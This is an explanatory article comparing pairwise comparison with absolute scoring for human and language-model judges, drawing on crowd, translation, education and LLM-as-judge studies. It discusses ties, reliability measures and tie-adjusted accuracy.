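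The advantage of comparing varies widely by task. People who compared distances directly identified which pair of cities was farther apart 83% of the time. Using workers' distance estimates to choose the farther pair was about as accurate as guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The advantage was only four percentage points for ages and six for spelling.

Familiarity with the units may explain some of this. Few people can give a piano note's frequency in hertz, but many can hear which of two notes is higher. By contrast, most people have had plenty of practice guessing ages in years. Spelling mistakes are a different case, because a careful worker has to look for them in both paragraphs whether the task is to count them or to say which paragraph has more. Seven tasks are too few to test this explanation, but it fits the model above, in which comparing helps most when people find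 it hard to turn an impression into a number.

### A second look at the crowd data

Shah and colleagues also reported that comparing was faster. The median worker took 84 seconds to compare the city distances and 305 seconds to estimate them. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed six of the seven tasks, and its totals imply that each scorer estimated 16 distances while each comparer made only eight comparisons. Dividing the median times by these counts gives about 19 seconds per estimate and 10.5 seconds per comparison, so comparing was still faster per answer, but by a smaller ratio. In the other five reanalysed tasks, scorers also gave twice as many answers as comparers.

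| Task | Whole task, comparing | Whole task, scoring | Per comparison | Per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 84 s | 305 s | 10.5 s | 19.1 s |
| Piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 13.2 s | 13.4 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 144 s | 525 s | 36.0 s | 65.6 s |
| Ages | 31 s | 70 s | 6.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Search results | 105 s | 185 s | 10.5 s | 9.3 s |
| Taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 50.2 s | 34.2 s |

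A single comparison was much quicker than a single score for distances and spelling, about as quick for piano notes and ages, and slower for search results and taglines. The relevant column depends on how the answers will be used. Comparing two photographs to find out which shows the older person takes less than half as long as scoring both. To put ten photographs in order, we can score each one, which takes 70 seconds and covers all 45 possible pairs. Five comparisons take 31 seconds but cover only five of those pairs.

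We can use the same totals to check whether the differences in error could be due to chance. If every answer were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points for both distances and ages, 8 for piano notes and 10 for spelling. The true margins are wider, because answers from the same worker tend to be right or wrong together. The 29-point difference for distances is far too large to be due to chance, and the 11-point difference for piano notes is probably too large as well. The differences for ages and spelling could easily be due to chance.

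Rastogi and colleagues tested whether each item beat each other item equally often in direct comparisons and in sorted scores. Over all six tasks together, the rates differed (p = 0.003, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about three times in 1,000 if the rates were really the same). This is further evidence that people don't compare by scoring first.

When the tasks were tested separately, however, only the age task showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). For city distances, p was 0.75 even though the error rates were far apart. The test may have had too little data, since it doesn't use the right answers and requires several verdicts on the same pair. The 16 distances make 120 possible pairs, and different workers saw different pairings, so each pair would have had only about three verdicts in each format. In the age task, answers were concentrated on fewer pairs,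 which makes a difference easier to detect. The combined result may therefore rest largely on the age task, where comparing was barely more accurate than scoring.

Also, the test can only show that the formats differ, not which one is better. Even if people are clearly more accurate when they compare single pairs, a ranking of many answers built from those comparisons may not be more accurate, because each comparison gives only one bit of information.

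### Professional translators

City distances have right answers and take seconds to judge, which is not true of most of the outputs that language models produce. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested professional translators on their ordinary work. The translators judged machine translations of news from Chinese to English and from English to German in three formats:

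- In the single format, they saw one translation and marked each error with its type and severity, from which the researchers calculated a score.
- In the side-by-side format, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations at once.
- In the ranking format, they saw two translations and said which was better, or that they were about the same, without marking errors.

The same three translators judged a given passage in every format. The table shows how much they agreed on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges.

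| Languages | Single | Side by side | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Asking which translation was better hardly improved agreement. The only sizeable gain came from marking errors with both translations in view, and only for German. Song and colleagues conclude that comparison improved agreement, but concede that the improvement for these experts wasn't significant. In both formats that showed two translations, agreement was highest on the shortest passages, as we would expect if longer texts strain the memory.

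Seeing both translations had a much larger effect on consistency. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, the translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time in the single format, but 68% of the time side by side. For German the figure rose from 45% to 79%. When a translator marks an error in one translation but misses it in the other, the scores can differ even if the translations are equally good. This may be why the single format produced so few ties, about 7%, compared with 12 to 17% side by side and 16 to 19% in the ranking format.

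Some of the improvement may have come from experience, since the translators did the single format in 2023 and the other two in 2024. Their consistency across translations they had never seen together also rose, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpened the translators' sense of what counts as an error, but an extra year of practice could also explain the rise.

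The format made little difference to which translation system won. The researchers chose ten pairs of systems of similar quality, and all three formats produced the same winner in nine. In the tenth, ranking gave a different winner from the other two formats, but by a margin that could be due to chance. Averaging over many passages had apparently removed most of the extra noise in the single scores. Ranking cost about a third less than the single format, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to know which system is better, but not for a developer who needs to know what the errors are in order to fix them.

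### The same people judging the same replies both ways

Song and colleagues tested pairwise comparison against a demanding form of scoring in which people look for errors. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used a simpler form of scoring in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 chatbot conversations, each with two possible replies, in both formats at different times. The students rated each reply from 1 to 5, and also chose the better reply in each pair or said they had no preference. Two students judged each conversation, with deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant.

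Comparing had no clear advantage. The two students made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared directly and 54% of the time when the researchers sorted their ratings. Agreement corrected for chance was almost identical, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for sorted ratings. The students preferred opposite replies more often in direct comparisons (19%) than in sorted ratings (14%), where ties were common and didn't count as contradictions.

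Only about a quarter of the conversations that caused strong disagreement among the students in one format did so in the other. Each student's ratings also implied the same choice as their direct comparison only 60% of the time, on average. Changing the format altered about as many verdicts as changing the student. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons measure different things, or at least different aspects of the same thing.

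Noise could produce the same results. If a strong disagreement is often just one careless judgement, we wouldn't expect it to recur on the same conversation, whatever the format. The students didn't repeat their judgements in the same format, which would have been needed to tell whether noise or the change of format was responsible. In the study of chatbot memory described earlier, people often changed their choices when they repeated a comparison after three days, even though the format was the same. Combining the two kinds of judgement also left agreement on the disputed conversations no better than chance.

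Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried language models with at most eight billion parameters as annotators. In one method, they measured how well a model predicted each reply and treated the better-predicted one as its choice. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with the students. Their choices were closer to the students' comparisons than to the students' ratings, and larger models were closer to the students than smaller ones. Asking the models directly for a rating or a preference gave worse results, with correlations of 0.25 or less. These models are far weaker than today's LLM judges, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that annotators can agree closely with one another and still disagree with the people they are meant to imitate.

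### Judging whether a comment is toxic

Comparison looks better when the alternative is a yes-or-no label. Companies that want to detect toxic comments often ask several people whether a comment is toxic and go with the majority. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) simulated raters comparing pairs of items instead, and used Elo, a chess rating system, to convert the results into scores. These scores classified the items more accurately than majority voting in most conditions where raters' opinions varied.

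The main reason is that a comparison removes the effect of where each person draws the line, just as it removed the harsh judge's severity in the first section. In an invented example, six people all rate a comment 5 out of 10 for toxicity. Three of them call a comment toxic if it rates at least 4, 6 and 7 respectively, so they vote two to one that this one isn't toxic. The other three draw the line at 3, 4 and 6, so they vote two to one that it is. If we instead ask whether it is more toxic than a comment they all rate at 3, all six say yes.

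This result supports comparison, but not the claim that people lack an inner scale. Every rater in the simulation has an inner sense of how toxic each item is, and comparing helps because it avoids each rater's personal cut-off. The result also doesn't show that comparisons beat graded scores. A score of 5 from each of the six people would have shown that they agreed, but their yes-or-no votes did not show this.

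Comparing doesn't remove prejudices that raters share, such as seeing comments as more toxic when they mention gay people. But Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that majority voting made this kind of bias worse, and that comparisons were less likely to do so.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Comparison perhaps has its keenest supporters in schools. Teachers see two essays at a time on a screen and choose the better one. A program then turns all their choices into a scale, usually with the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. Song and colleagues cite Pollitt (2012), Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2022) and Jones and Davies (2024) as showing that this method makes teachers' assessment of writing more consistent and accurate.

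The reliability figure that supporters usually quote is called *scale separation reliability*. It is the share of the variation in the essays' estimated qualities that isn't due to error:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

If the estimates have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 1, the reliability is 0.75. But both numbers come from the same model and the same verdicts, so the reliability is only as accurate as the model's error estimate.

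That estimate can be badly wrong when the program chooses pairs based on earlier results. In *adaptive* comparative judgement, the method that Pollitt described, the program tends to pair essays that have done about equally well so far, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides very little information. But some essays do well early on through luck. The program then pairs them with other early winners, and if they lose, the model hardly lowers their scores, because it rates their opponents highly too. Early luck therefore spreads the scores out, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, used simulations in 2015 to show that adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient. Even if all the essays were equally good and the judges chose at random, the reported reliability could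 be well above zero.

Choosing the pairs at random avoids this problem. A more direct check is to split the judges into two groups, have each group build its own scale, and see how closely the scales match. Neither method addresses a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer essays.

Comparative judgement also gets more readings per essay than ordinary marking does. An essay might take part in ten comparisons but receive only one mark. Suppose that a single mark has a reliability of 0.6. By a standard formula for averaging independent marks, the mean of ten would have a reliability of

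(10 × 0.6) / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 0.94

A reliability of 0.9 from ten comparisons therefore does not prove that teachers compare better than they mark, because ten ordinary marks might have been just as reliable. In a fair trial, teachers would spend the same amount of time on each method, and a second group of teachers would then repeat the exercise.

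## What a score tells that a comparison does not

Comparative judgement can rank a set of essays, but a school may also need to know which ones pass. The ranking alone can't show that, because all of the essays might deserve to pass, or none of them. An absolute rating can show whether each essay passes, as long as the judge applies the right standard.

### Whether an output is good enough

Even a big win in a pairwise comparison doesn't show that an output is good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how people evaluate computer-generated gestures, points out that a poor method would probably beat a very poor one by a wide margin.

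Collecting more comparisons doesn't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. Only the gaps between scores matter in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, so three answers with latent qualities of 8, 6 and 5 have the same win probabilities as three with qualities of 4, 2 and 1. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, handle this ambiguity by requiring the qualities to add up to zero, which makes the average zero whether the whole batch is excellent or useless.

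An output's level of quality matters when a developer has to decide whether to use it at all. *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), which is about programs that turn data into sentences, mentions uses for both formats. A program can rank several candidate sentences and pick the best, or it can check a sentence's rating against a threshold and act differently if the rating is too low.

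Comparisons can show how good an output is, and not only which of two is better, if the quality of one output is already known. If examiners agree that a certain essay only just passes, judges can compare every other essay with it. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by treating every rating as a comparison between an item and a hidden threshold, which its model estimates from the data. On this view, someone who scores an essay is comparing it with a standard in their head. The standard is useful because the judge applies it to every essay, but harsh and lenient judges have different standards.

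### Gains on different prompts

A developer choosing between two language models has to weigh improvements on one prompt against losses on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with three prompts in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Model A avoids a serious medical error on the first, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is clearly the better model.

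They also prove that no method can always find the preferred model from verdicts alone. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares mostly about medicine and the other mostly about style. Their verdicts are identical, so any method that uses only verdicts must recommend the same model to both. If they want different models, the recommendation is wrong for at least one of them, however many verdicts the method has.

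The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of an improvement from how often it wins, but win rates can hide how serious a fault is. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake and an answer with dangerous medical advice might both lose nearly every time, and the model would then rate the two faults as equally serious. Most datasets also have only one verdict per pair, which isn't enough to show how often one answer would beat the other.

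Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two responses rather than the worse one. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs, and labellers said this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In a small test with 401 cases, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall. A training method that used the amounts chose a preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices between responses.

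The results were weaker when the researchers trained a full chatbot. The version trained on amounts and the version trained on verdicts favoured the response that people preferred about equally often (51.6% and 51.1% of the time). When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed in style, the version trained on amounts did worse (55.6% against 66.7%), as we would expect if the amounts had shifted training towards more important faults.

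This is good evidence that the size of a difference is worth measuring, but it isn't direct evidence for absolute rating, since the labellers saw both responses and put a hypothetical price on the difference. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary five-point scales for this purpose because a step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as a step from 4 to 5. Even with equal steps, a two-point gain on a medical question could matter far more than a two-point gain on a limerick, and a rating for quality alone wouldn't show that.

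### Judging 100 outputs

Scoring n outputs takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, so the difference grows quickly with n.

| Plan for 100 outputs | Judgements | Outputs to read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Score each output once | 100 | 100 |
| Compare each output with 10 others | 500 | 1,000 |
| Compare every pair once | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Adding one output to a set of 100 requires one more score, or 100 more comparisons if every pair is compared. However, few people need all 4,950 pairs. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues shows that a well-chosen sparse set of pairs can be about as efficient per comparison as the full set, so the middle row is a fairer comparison with scoring. Long outputs still require a lot of reading, although a judge who remembers an essay from an earlier pair may not need to reread it in full.

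A single score can also carry more information than a single comparison. A ten-point scale allows up to 3.3 bits and a 100-point scale up to 6.6, while a comparison that doesn't allow ties gives at most one. Identifying the correct order of 100 outputs takes about 525 bits, and therefore at least that many comparisons on average if all orders are equally likely. But 100 ten-point scores carry at most 332 bits, so they can't produce a complete order, and many outputs must tie.

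Real judgements carry less information than these limits. For example, OpenAI's raters gave most summaries a 7 out of 7 for factual accuracy. If 70% of scores are 7s and the rest are spread evenly over the other six grades, each score carries at most 1.7 bits rather than 2.8, and some of that is noise. A comparison also carries less, just 0.14 bits, if the better output wins 98% of the time and we already know which one it is.

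### When judges use different scales

Coarse ratings can be a very inefficient way to get a precise ranking. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) studied people who all agree on the order of a set of items but have different cut-offs for liking an item. A person's ratings can separate two items only if that person's cut-off falls between them, so when two items are very close, it may take many people to find one whose ratings separate them.

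The number of people needed to rank n items almost perfectly from ratings grows in proportion to n², while the number of comparisons needed grows only as n log n. For 100 items, n² is 10,000 and n log₂ n is about 660, though these are growth rates rather than exact counts. The result favours comparisons partly because it assumes that people never make mistakes, even on close pairs. A rough ranking needs far fewer people. If the number of people grows only in proportion to n, ratings can still place items within a roughly constant distance of their true rank on average.

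Scores can be useful even when the judges have different, unknown standards. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two judges who each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither judge compares the items, so a method that uses only each judge's ranking can do no better than guess.

The harsh and lenient judges from the first section show how scores can help. If the lenient judge scores A, the better answer, and the harsh judge scores B, A gets a 9 and B gets a 4, so A leads by five points. If the judges swap answers, A gets a 6 and B gets a 7, so B leads by one. The lead is larger when the better answer is ahead, and Wang and Shah prove that this is true for any two judges whose scores rise with quality.

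Always picking the higher score would be right half the time here. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher score with a probability that rises with the size of the lead, for example

P(pick the higher score) = ½ × (1 + lead / (1 + lead))

When A leads by five points, this rule picks A 92% of the time. When B leads by one point, it picks B 75% of the time and A 25%. Overall, it picks the better answer 58% of the time. The gain can be much smaller with other judges, but the rule always beats guessing. Wang and Shah note that quick crowd work may not fit their assumptions, because workers' scores may not match their own rankings and comparisons are often easier.

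### When less noise is worth less detail

A score carries more detail than a verdict, but the previous section showed that scores can also contain more error. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two balance when the goal is to estimate the quality of every output. If n scores are spread evenly over d outputs, each output gets n/d scores. Averaging them leaves an average squared error of

error of scores = d × σ(score)² / n

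With 100 outputs and 1,000 scores, each with one point of noise, the squared error is 0.1, so estimates are typically off by about 0.3 points. This calculation treats all error as independent noise and leaves out fixed differences in severity between raters.

For comparisons spread evenly over every pair, Shah and colleagues proved that the error of the best method, in the worst case, lies between

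0.0008 × κ × d × σ(comparison)² / n

and

(5 / κ²) × d × σ(comparison)² / n

The factor κ equals Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)), where σ is the comparison noise and B is a limit on how far any output's quality is from the average. κ is close to 0.25 when the outputs differ little in quality relative to the noise, and falls towards zero as they spread out.

All three formulas contain d/n, so once there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply, doubling the number of judgements halves the error in both formats, and doubling the number of outputs doubles it. Comparisons have the smaller error if their noise is low enough, and the threshold doesn't depend on the number of outputs or judgements. Although the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs, comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about A and C, so each pair doesn't need to be measured precisely on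 its own.

The spread matters because a verdict gives little information about the size of a large gap. If one output nearly always wins, the gap could be large or enormous. Close pairs are harder to judge but better for measuring gaps. In Thurstone's model, a verdict on a pair whose gap is twice the comparison noise carries only about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as a verdict on two equal outputs.

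The theorem doesn't show when comparisons become more accurate than scores, because its two limits differ by a factor of at least 400,000. For outputs of similar quality, a standard large-sample approximation puts the error of comparisons at about 0.79 × d × σ(comparison)² / n, which makes them more accurate if their noise is less than 1.13 times the noise in a score. For ordering a single pair, the threshold was 1.41 times. It is lower here because a verdict doesn't record the size of the gap between two outputs. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and estimating the noise before choosing a format.

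### What five workers could estimate

Shah and colleagues also tested the two formats on three of their crowd tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers who had scored items and five who had compared them, and used each group's answers to estimate the true values. They then rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. The table shows averages over 100 draws.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
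|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparing nearly halved the squared error for city distances, the task where single comparisons also had the largest advantage. The five comparers made only 40 comparisons in total, while the five scorers made 80 estimates. For spelling, scoring was ahead by 0.008, which is negligible given standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.21 between draws. The difference for piano notes was also small relative to the variation between draws. Comparing gave a better rank correlation in all three tasks, but only the advantage for distances was large relative to this variation.

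Some of these errors are large in absolute terms. If the true values were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, answering 0 for every item would give a squared error of about 0.4.

The test also removed one of the main advantages of scores. A group that estimated every distance at half its true value would have had no error after rescaling. Rescaling is fair if someone already knows the shortest and longest distances, but not if the scores are needed to find the distances.

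### Formats between the two

A judge comparing two outputs can also say how much better one is. In the ranking format that Song and colleagues tested with professional translators, the five options ran from the first translation being "much better" to the second being "much better". Five options can convey up to 2.3 bits per judgement, but they still don't show whether either translation is good. This format can also hide small differences. For the one pair of systems where ranking produced a different winner from the other formats, 37% of comparisons were ties, against 17% when translators marked errors in one translation at a time.

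Marking errors in two translations side by side gives each its own score, but that score might depend on the other translation. The translators judged GPT-4's German translations twice. Its average score was −0.29 beside another system's translations and −0.31 beside human ones, so the other translation made little difference, at least for this system.

Judges can also score more than two outputs together. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used a method called RankME to compare text-generating systems in a competition. Crowd workers saw outputs from five systems at once and ranked them, with ties allowed, so each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. RankME builds on magnitude estimation, in which people score a sentence relative to a reference sentence whose score is fixed. The paper reports that RankME makes people's ratings significantly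 more consistent than other methods.

Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, used ratings to decide which comparisons to make. They studied light fields, which are images recorded from many viewpoints, after compression and other processing. Each observer first rated how much worse each processed version looked than the original, on a four-level scale. The observer then compared two versions only if they had given both the same rating and that rating was one of the two middle levels. Twenty observers at one laboratory made an average of 177 comparisons each, whereas comparing every pair of versions of the same scene would have taken 1,236.

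The combined scores from a second laboratory predicted the first laboratory's choices better than the first laboratory's own ratings did, with an average log-likelihood of −1.06 compared with −1.12 (closer to zero is better). But the ratings were at a disadvantage because the test used only pairs that the observer had rated equal. Both sets of scores were also too confident about these close pairs, since predicting a 50% chance for every pair would have scored −0.69.

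Combining formats is easier if ratings and comparisons measure the same thing. For images, *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) found a linear relation between average ratings and the qualities estimated from comparisons. Where this relation holds, a few ratings can tie a scale built from comparisons to absolute levels of quality. It may not hold for chatbot replies, since the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often preferred different replies in the two formats.

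Fageot and colleagues used simulations to study how to divide a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. Mixing the two brought no benefit when they cost the same and the program chose items and pairs at random. Mixing helped a great deal when comparisons cost more than ratings, accuracy mattered most for the best items, and the program used ratings to find promising items to compare. In one simulation of 100 items, a comparison cost as much as eight yes-or-no ratings. A correlation measure that gives extra weight to the best items was about 0.6 for either format alone and above 0.9 for a mixture, even when only 10% of the budget went to comparisons.

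That simulation allowed 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, far more than most projects could collect. The version that used only comparisons had to choose its pairs at random, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing better pairs rather than from mixing the formats.

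## Whether language models compare more accurately than they score

For people, the advantage of comparing over scoring varies a lot by task. Early results for language models seemed to favour comparison more consistently. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) found that open models of moderate size ranked texts much better by comparing them than by scoring them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still tend to favour comparison, but they trace much of its advantage to ties between scores, which a developer can often break without switching to comparison.

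### How a model produces a score or a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. If a model is asked to score a reply from 1 to 9, it might give "7" a probability of 60%, "8" 30% and "6" 10%. In the usual setup, the program takes the most likely token, records a 7 and discards the other probabilities.

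A comparison works the same way, except that the candidates are "A" and "B". Liusie and colleagues combine their probabilities into one number:

P(A is better) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If "A" has a probability of 45% and "B" has 30%, with the rest spread over other words, A wins with a probability of 60%. A developer who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

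Keeping only the most likely token harms scores more than comparisons. In a comparison, a model that leans even slightly towards A still picks A. In the scoring example, the 30% probability of an 8 is discarded, so the reply ties with every other reply whose most likely score is 7.

### Why scores bunch on a few values

These ties are common because models don't use the whole scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models score political texts from 1 to 9. When Llama-3.3-70B rated how negative campaign adverts were, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10.

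Models probably favour some numbers partly because those numbers are more common in their training text. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about a million times. Other preferences have less obvious causes, such as the preference for a score of 4 that *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) mentions a remedy by Asato and colleagues, who ask a model for random numbers to find which ones it favours, then adjust its score probabilities to compensate.

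Changing the numbers on a scale can change the result even when the task stays the same. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) tested judges on several numerical ranges and converted all the scores to a common range. With one of the altered ranges, 24% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on an ordinary five-point scale.

Bunching is a problem when it ties outputs that differ in quality. Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for replies to the same prompt. The reference scores tied on 16.1% of pairs and GPT-5's tied on 66.5%, so most of GPT-5's ties were between replies with different reference scores. GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, roughly the number of multiples of five in that range.

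### What the ties cost

Someone who has to choose between two tied replies can only pick at random, and will be right half the time. A fair measure of accuracy therefore counts each tie as half right:

tie-adjusted accuracy = share not tied × accuracy when not tied + ½ × share tied

Landesberg tested GPT-5 in both formats on the same 7,000 pairs, and allowed it to call a tie when comparing.

| | Scoring | Comparing |
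|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-adjusted accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

*Recovery* measures the quality of the replies a judge chooses, on a scale where choosing at random scores 0% and always choosing the best reply scores 100%. The sample included 500 pairs in which one reply was deliberately bad, which makes the overall recovery higher than it would be on ordinary pairs.

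Most of the gain came from pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both replies the same score although the reference scores differed. When it compared those replies directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. These pairs made up just over half the total, so raising accuracy on them from 50% to 78.5% accounts for about 15 of the 20 points gained overall. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these replies apart even though it had given them the same score.

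The way researchers count ties can exaggerate the advantage of comparing. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether five LLM judges could recognise when a chatbot had made appropriate use of what it knew about its user. Each of 403 pairs contained one appropriate reply and one with a deliberate error. The judges gave the appropriate reply a higher score in 63.0% of pairs when rating replies from 1 to 5, and chose it in 89.0% when comparing the two directly. But 35.9% of the pairs had tied scores, so the judges scored the wrong reply higher only about 1% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, scoring is 81% accurate, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to eight.

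Whether a tie should count as half right depends on the job. A developer who must send one reply to a user has to break the tie. A developer looking for errors to fix could send the tied pairs to a person, and would have good reason to trust a judge that is right on 98% of the pairs it doesn't tie.

### A respectable correlation and poor choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across many prompts. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and the correlation was a moderate 0.47. But using GPT-5's scores to choose one of the four replies gave a recovery of only 21.0% and found the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking at random.

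An invented example shows how this can happen. Two replies to an easy question deserve a 9 and an 8, and two replies to a hard question deserve a 4 and a 3. A judge gives the first two an 8 each and the other two a 4 each. Its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the right ones because they reflect that the hard question got worse replies, but they don't show which reply to either question is better.

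GPT-5's scores had a milder form of the same problem. Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the reply's distance from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Its contribution to the overall correlation is

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

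The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got better replies, which doesn't help anyone choose between replies to the same prompt.

Including bad replies in a test can inflate the correlation further. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad ones, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the replies of similar quality. The overall correlation may be the right check for a developer comparing whole models across many prompts, but the correlation within prompts is much more informative for choosing a reply.

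The results also depended heavily on the judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, scores from the newer GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, while those from Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and a recovery of 18.6%.

### Choosing the best of four

In Landesberg's data, comparing gives a large gain when choosing between two replies, but the results conflict when choosing among four. On 3,741 prompts where some comparisons were available, combining them raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

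A stricter test collected every comparison and found the opposite.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from four scores | Recovery from six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparing depends on the judge and the task.

These samples are small, and some of the numbers are hard to explain. GPT-5's scores had a recovery of 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main test, which also asked it to choose among four replies. For both judges, using some of the six comparisons gave slightly better results than using all of them (14.5% and 73.2%), which looks more like chance than a real effect. The strict test is a good reason not to assume that a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets, but it is weak evidence that scoring is better.

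Developers can also break ties by asking for each score several times. In a 500-prompt pilot, at least two replies shared GPT-5's top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per reply cut this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties helps only to the extent that the extra scores are accurate. Repeating the scores only for the two leading replies, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 requests per prompt instead of 20.

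### Simulated landings and exam questions

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compared the formats as part of a study on training programs from comparisons alone. The study used a simple computer game in which a program tries to land a spacecraft. Yu wrote 2,046 factual descriptions of how flights continued from a given moment and used the game's own points as the reference. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the descriptions from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs, and ranked whole groups at once.

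| Judge | Scoring | Comparing pairs | Ranking a group | Scores tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

These accuracies count ties as half right. The stronger model was better at ranking but worse at scoring, because it gave nearly half the descriptions a 0 or a 9. Ties explain only part of the advantage of comparing. When the two scores differed, they were right only about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, which is still below the accuracy of direct comparison over all the pairs it was tested on.

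All the accuracies are modest, partly because of how the game, whose scores served as the reference, treated some landings. Both models were essentially perfect at telling a crash from a safe flight, but their judgments often differed from the game's scores on whether a spacecraft that had come to rest did better than one that ran out of time. In 76% of the flights that ran out of time, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but the game gave no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions did not mention the engines.

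Comparison also did better than scoring in a study of how well models predict the difficulty of medical exam questions for real candidates. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open models rate the difficulty of questions from two American licensing exams on a scale from 0 to 100. The same models also judged which of two questions was harder, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these judgments into a ranking. Comparisons had a higher rank correlation with real difficulty than ratings in 11 of 12 tests. For the best model, the correlation was 0.349 with ratings and 0.424 with comparisons on one exam, and 0.411 and 0.439 on the other.

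Each question got one rating but took part in at least 40 comparisons, each run in both orders, so comparing used about 40 times as many requests as rating. With only five comparisons per question, the ranking still beat the single rating in nine of the 12 tests, but the best model's lead on the second exam disappeared (0.402 against 0.411). Even this smaller design used five times as many requests as rating. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether averaging five ratings would have closed the gap.

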